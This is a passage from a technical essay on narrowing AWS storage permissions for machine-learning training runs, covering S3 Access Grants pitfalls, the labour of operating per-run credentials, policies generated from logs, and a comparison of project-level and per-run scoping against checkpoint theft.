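| Distillation | Read one checkpoint of the teacher | The permission lasts for weeks, although the job loads the teacher only at startup |
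| Resuming r0417 as r0503 | Read one checkpoint of r0417 | Each later restart inherits all the earlier permissions |
| Using a shared base model | Read `base/MODEL/` | The lab allows reading all of `base/`, or lets training jobs publish new models there |
| Debugging a colleague's run | A person reads one run for a day | The person joins a group that can read everything, and stays in it |

Evaluation is the most common reason to allow `runs/*`, but it often doesn't need such broad access. A dispatcher can start a short job for each checkpoint with a credential that covers only that checkpoint, and a separate program can compare the scores without access to the weights. If all 200 runs save a checkpoint every hour, this requires 4,800 credentials a day, which STS could issue in eight seconds.

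A distillation job doesn't need the extra permission if another service runs the teacher and the job only sends it requests. Much debugging requires the run's logs but not its weights, so a lab that keeps logs in a separate bucket will have fewer exceptions to grant.

On AWS, resuming a run under a new name can require an overly broad grant if the researcher copies the old checkpoint directly within S3, for example from `runs/r0417/` to `runs/r0503/`. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Access Grants plugin for boto3*, the guide to an add-on for AWS's Python library, the plugin authorizes a copy by finding the closest folder that contains both files and looking for a grant there. Here that folder is `runs/`, and a grant to read and write there covers all 200 runs. It is safer to leave the checkpoint where it is and let r0503 read it until r0503 saves its first checkpoint.

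The same plugin can restore a job's broad access without anyone granting an exception. AWS's sample code turns on a fallback setting that makes the plugin use the job's original credentials if it can't get any from S3 Access Grants for any reason. If r0417 still runs under the old shared role, S3 Access Grants denies its request for r0388's checkpoint, but the plugin then uses the role and the request succeeds. Even with the setting off, the plugin falls back for operations that S3 Access Grants doesn't support, so the job's own role should have no storage permissions.

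A few broad exceptions do little harm if few people can use them. If five evaluation jobs can read every run, and each job again has a 0.1% chance of leaking its credential in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5%, compared with 18% when all 200 jobs have that access. But if any researcher can start a job under the evaluation role, so can an intruder in any researcher's account. The lab should control who may submit evaluation jobs and what code those jobs run as strictly as it controls the broker.

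### Refused requests, old identities and wrong records

When AWS refuses a request from r0417, the cause may be in any of several policies. AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI training* lists the places to check: the role's policy, the encryption key's policy, any permissions boundary, the bucket policy and, if another account owns the data, the settings in both accounts. A lab that uses session policies has to check those too. The details are easy to get wrong, and even the guide includes `s3:ListObject` among the permissions a training job needs. AWS has no such permission, and the correct one is `s3:ListBucket`.

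AWS may also refuse a run if its new identity hasn't taken effect yet. AWS's *How to manage EKS Pod Identities at scale using Argo CD* handles this delay with a small job that checks the permissions first.

Deleting identities takes little time if the lab does it steadily. At 20 finished runs a day and perhaps four calls for each role, the cleanup makes 80 calls a day. Deleting a backlog of 1,000 forgotten roles at once could stop new runs from starting, because AWS could throttle the whole account. Red Hat's *Reduce AWS IAM API calls to prevent rate limiting failures* reports that its installer made enough calls to risk this while removing old resources.

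If the register of runs lists r0417 as finished while the run is still training, the broker refuses the next renewal, and somebody soon notices. But if the register lists a dead run as active, or keeps an exception that nobody needs any more, nothing fails, so the lab has to look for these errors deliberately. It can, for instance, compare the register with the scheduler's list of jobs every night and give every exception an end date.

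Nobody has published the hours that this takes for training jobs, so the following estimate rests on assumptions that a lab should replace with its own figures:

- One launch in 20 meets a wrongly refused request. That is 7 a week, at 45 minutes each, or 5.3 hours.
- People ask for 10 exceptions a week that somebody has to approve, at 10 minutes each, or 1.7 hours.
- Cleanup and checking the register take 2 hours.

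The total is 9 hours a week, a little under a quarter of one engineer's time. If an engineer costs the lab $400,000 a year, that is about $90,000 a year, which would pay for the GPUs of the 4,096-process run for 11 hours. That cost is trivial for a lab with runs of that size, but it could be the strongest argument against narrow credentials for a team of five with small runs.

Building the system takes more work than running it. According to AWS, Pinterest reported that it was using its new access system, which includes a service that issues credentials, 22 months after the two companies first met about it. The project included three months of design sessions, and AWS had to raise a limit on access groups per person from 10 to 30. At Airbnb, Bramsen writes, connecting access control to one new system took months when it should have taken a day or two. Both companies were controlling thousands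 of employees' access to many kinds of data, which is much harder than controlling access for 200 jobs that use storage in nearly the same way. Pinterest also started before AWS had released some of the features it needed. A lab could probably build a broker for one bucket in weeks, but moving every training program over to it may well take longer.

### Policies generated from access logs

Software can write some of the policies. Companies have wanted this for a long time, because developers have an incentive to choose broad permissions and get on with their work. Travis McPeak, then a security engineer at Netflix, described in 2018 how the company recorded which permissions each application used and automatically removed the rest. Manual review couldn't keep up with the number of applications.

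AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy from up to 90 days of a role's CloudTrail activity, but it is a poor fit for checkpoints. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool doesn't identify data events, which include reading and writing S3 objects. Its draft can therefore show that r0417 used S3, but not that it read `base/MODEL/`. The draft also contains placeholders for bucket and object names, so a person has to fill in the part of the policy that limits a job to its own run.

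The tool reviews refused requests as well as successful ones. If an intruder inside r0417 tried and failed to list the account's roles, the draft could include permission to list them, so an engineer has to read the draft before using it.

ramimac.me's *Steampipe + Access Advisor* points out that AWS's separate record of when a role last used each permission mostly omits data events, so it has the same gap. AWS's paid search for unused permissions cost $0.20 per role per month when it started in 2023, or $40 a month for 200 roles, so price isn't an obstacle.

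In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) present a better tool, which tightens an AWS role's policy in less than a minute. They checked that the new policies also allowed requests they had withheld from the program. This is a good test of everyday work, but the withheld requests come from the same log as the others, so the test provides little evidence about rare events, such as resuming after a crash.

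Reading the code avoids that problem because the code for resuming is there even if it has never run. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, did this for small cloud programs on AWS Lambda. Their software finds every call to a cloud service in the source code and compares the permissions those calls need with the ones in the policy. For a training job, it would find the calls that read and write checkpoints but usually not the run ID, which the launcher supplies.

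Neither logs nor code can therefore replace the register as the source of r0417's two paths. A ten-day run would also end before producing 90 days of logs. Logs are more useful for checking the exceptions. If an evaluation job has permission to read 200 runs but its object-level log shows that it read 12 in the past three months, the lab can ask whether the job needs access to the rest.

### Four levels of scoping

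The lab could also compromise between one shared role and full separation by giving each project its own role, or by letting every run read everything but write only to its own prefix.

To compare these, assume the 200 runs belong to 20 projects of 10 runs each, and the lab starts 600 runs a month. Of those 600, 60 need to read another run's checkpoints to resume, merge or distill. People also debug a colleague's run 40 times a month. Of these 100 cases, 80 stay within one project. Five permanent evaluation jobs read runs across the whole lab. Publishing base models needs separate permission at every level, so the table leaves it out.

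| Level | Runs a leaked credential can read | Runs it can alter | Roles to manage | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared role | 200 | 200 | 1 | None |
| One role per project | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 a month, and 5 permanent |
| Writing limited by run, shared reading | 200 | 1 | 1 with session tags, or 200 | Almost none |
| Full per-run scoping | 1 | 1 | 1 with session tags, or 200 | 100 a month, and 5 permanent |

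The scheduler can approve many of the 100 exceptions by itself, because whoever starts r0503 from a checkpoint of r0417 usually has access to r0417 already. If it approves all 60 that come from jobs, people have to approve only the remaining 40, which are for debugging. This matches the 10 a week in the labour estimate.

Restricting only write access stops a compromised job from destroying another run or planting altered weights in it, though it does nothing to prevent theft. Researchers rarely need to write into someone else's run, so hardly anyone would notice the change.

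There is a good case for stopping at project-level roles when the concern is theft. With the same 0.1% chance of a leak per job, the lab can expect 0.2 leaks a year. Given how many runs each leak exposes, the expected exposure is 40 runs a year under the shared role, 2 with a role per project and 0.2 with full scoping. Project roles remove 95% of the expected exposure and need a fifth as many monthly exceptions as full scoping. Moving from project roles to full scoping would also protect less than these figures suggest, because runs in one project often start from the same base model and differ only in their settings, so a thief who has one of them gains little from the other nine.

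That calculation depends on projects of equal size, which real labs are unlikely to have. Suppose one project has 100 runs and ten others have 10 each. Half of all leaks then happen in the large project and expose 100 runs each, while the other half expose 10 each, for an average of 55. Expected exposure rises from 2 runs a year to 11. The large project probably also has the lab's most valuable model.

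Project roles also let every job overwrite the checkpoints of other jobs in its project. The lab can fix this by letting each run read its whole project but write only to its own prefix. This adds almost no exceptions.

The measurements by Yeboah-Duako and Datta are limited evidence for giving each training job its own policy. In the 789 applications they studied, the ratio of excess permissions was 95.94 where all of an application's functions shared one policy, and 3.60 where each function had its own. But they counted kinds of permission, and nearly all training jobs need the same few. A shared project role instead gives a job access to more objects, which the study didn't set out to measure for anything like a checkpoint. Developers who write a policy for each function may also be more careful in general, which could explain some of the difference.

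A better argument for full scoping is that project boundaries tend to weaken over time. A researcher who needs a checkpoint from another project can ask for an exception, or can register the new run under that project and get access to everything in it. Nothing fails when this happens, and after a year the largest project may contain most of the lab's runs. Per-run scoping has the same weakness if people approve exceptions without looking at them, but each exception names a run, so an auditor can count them.
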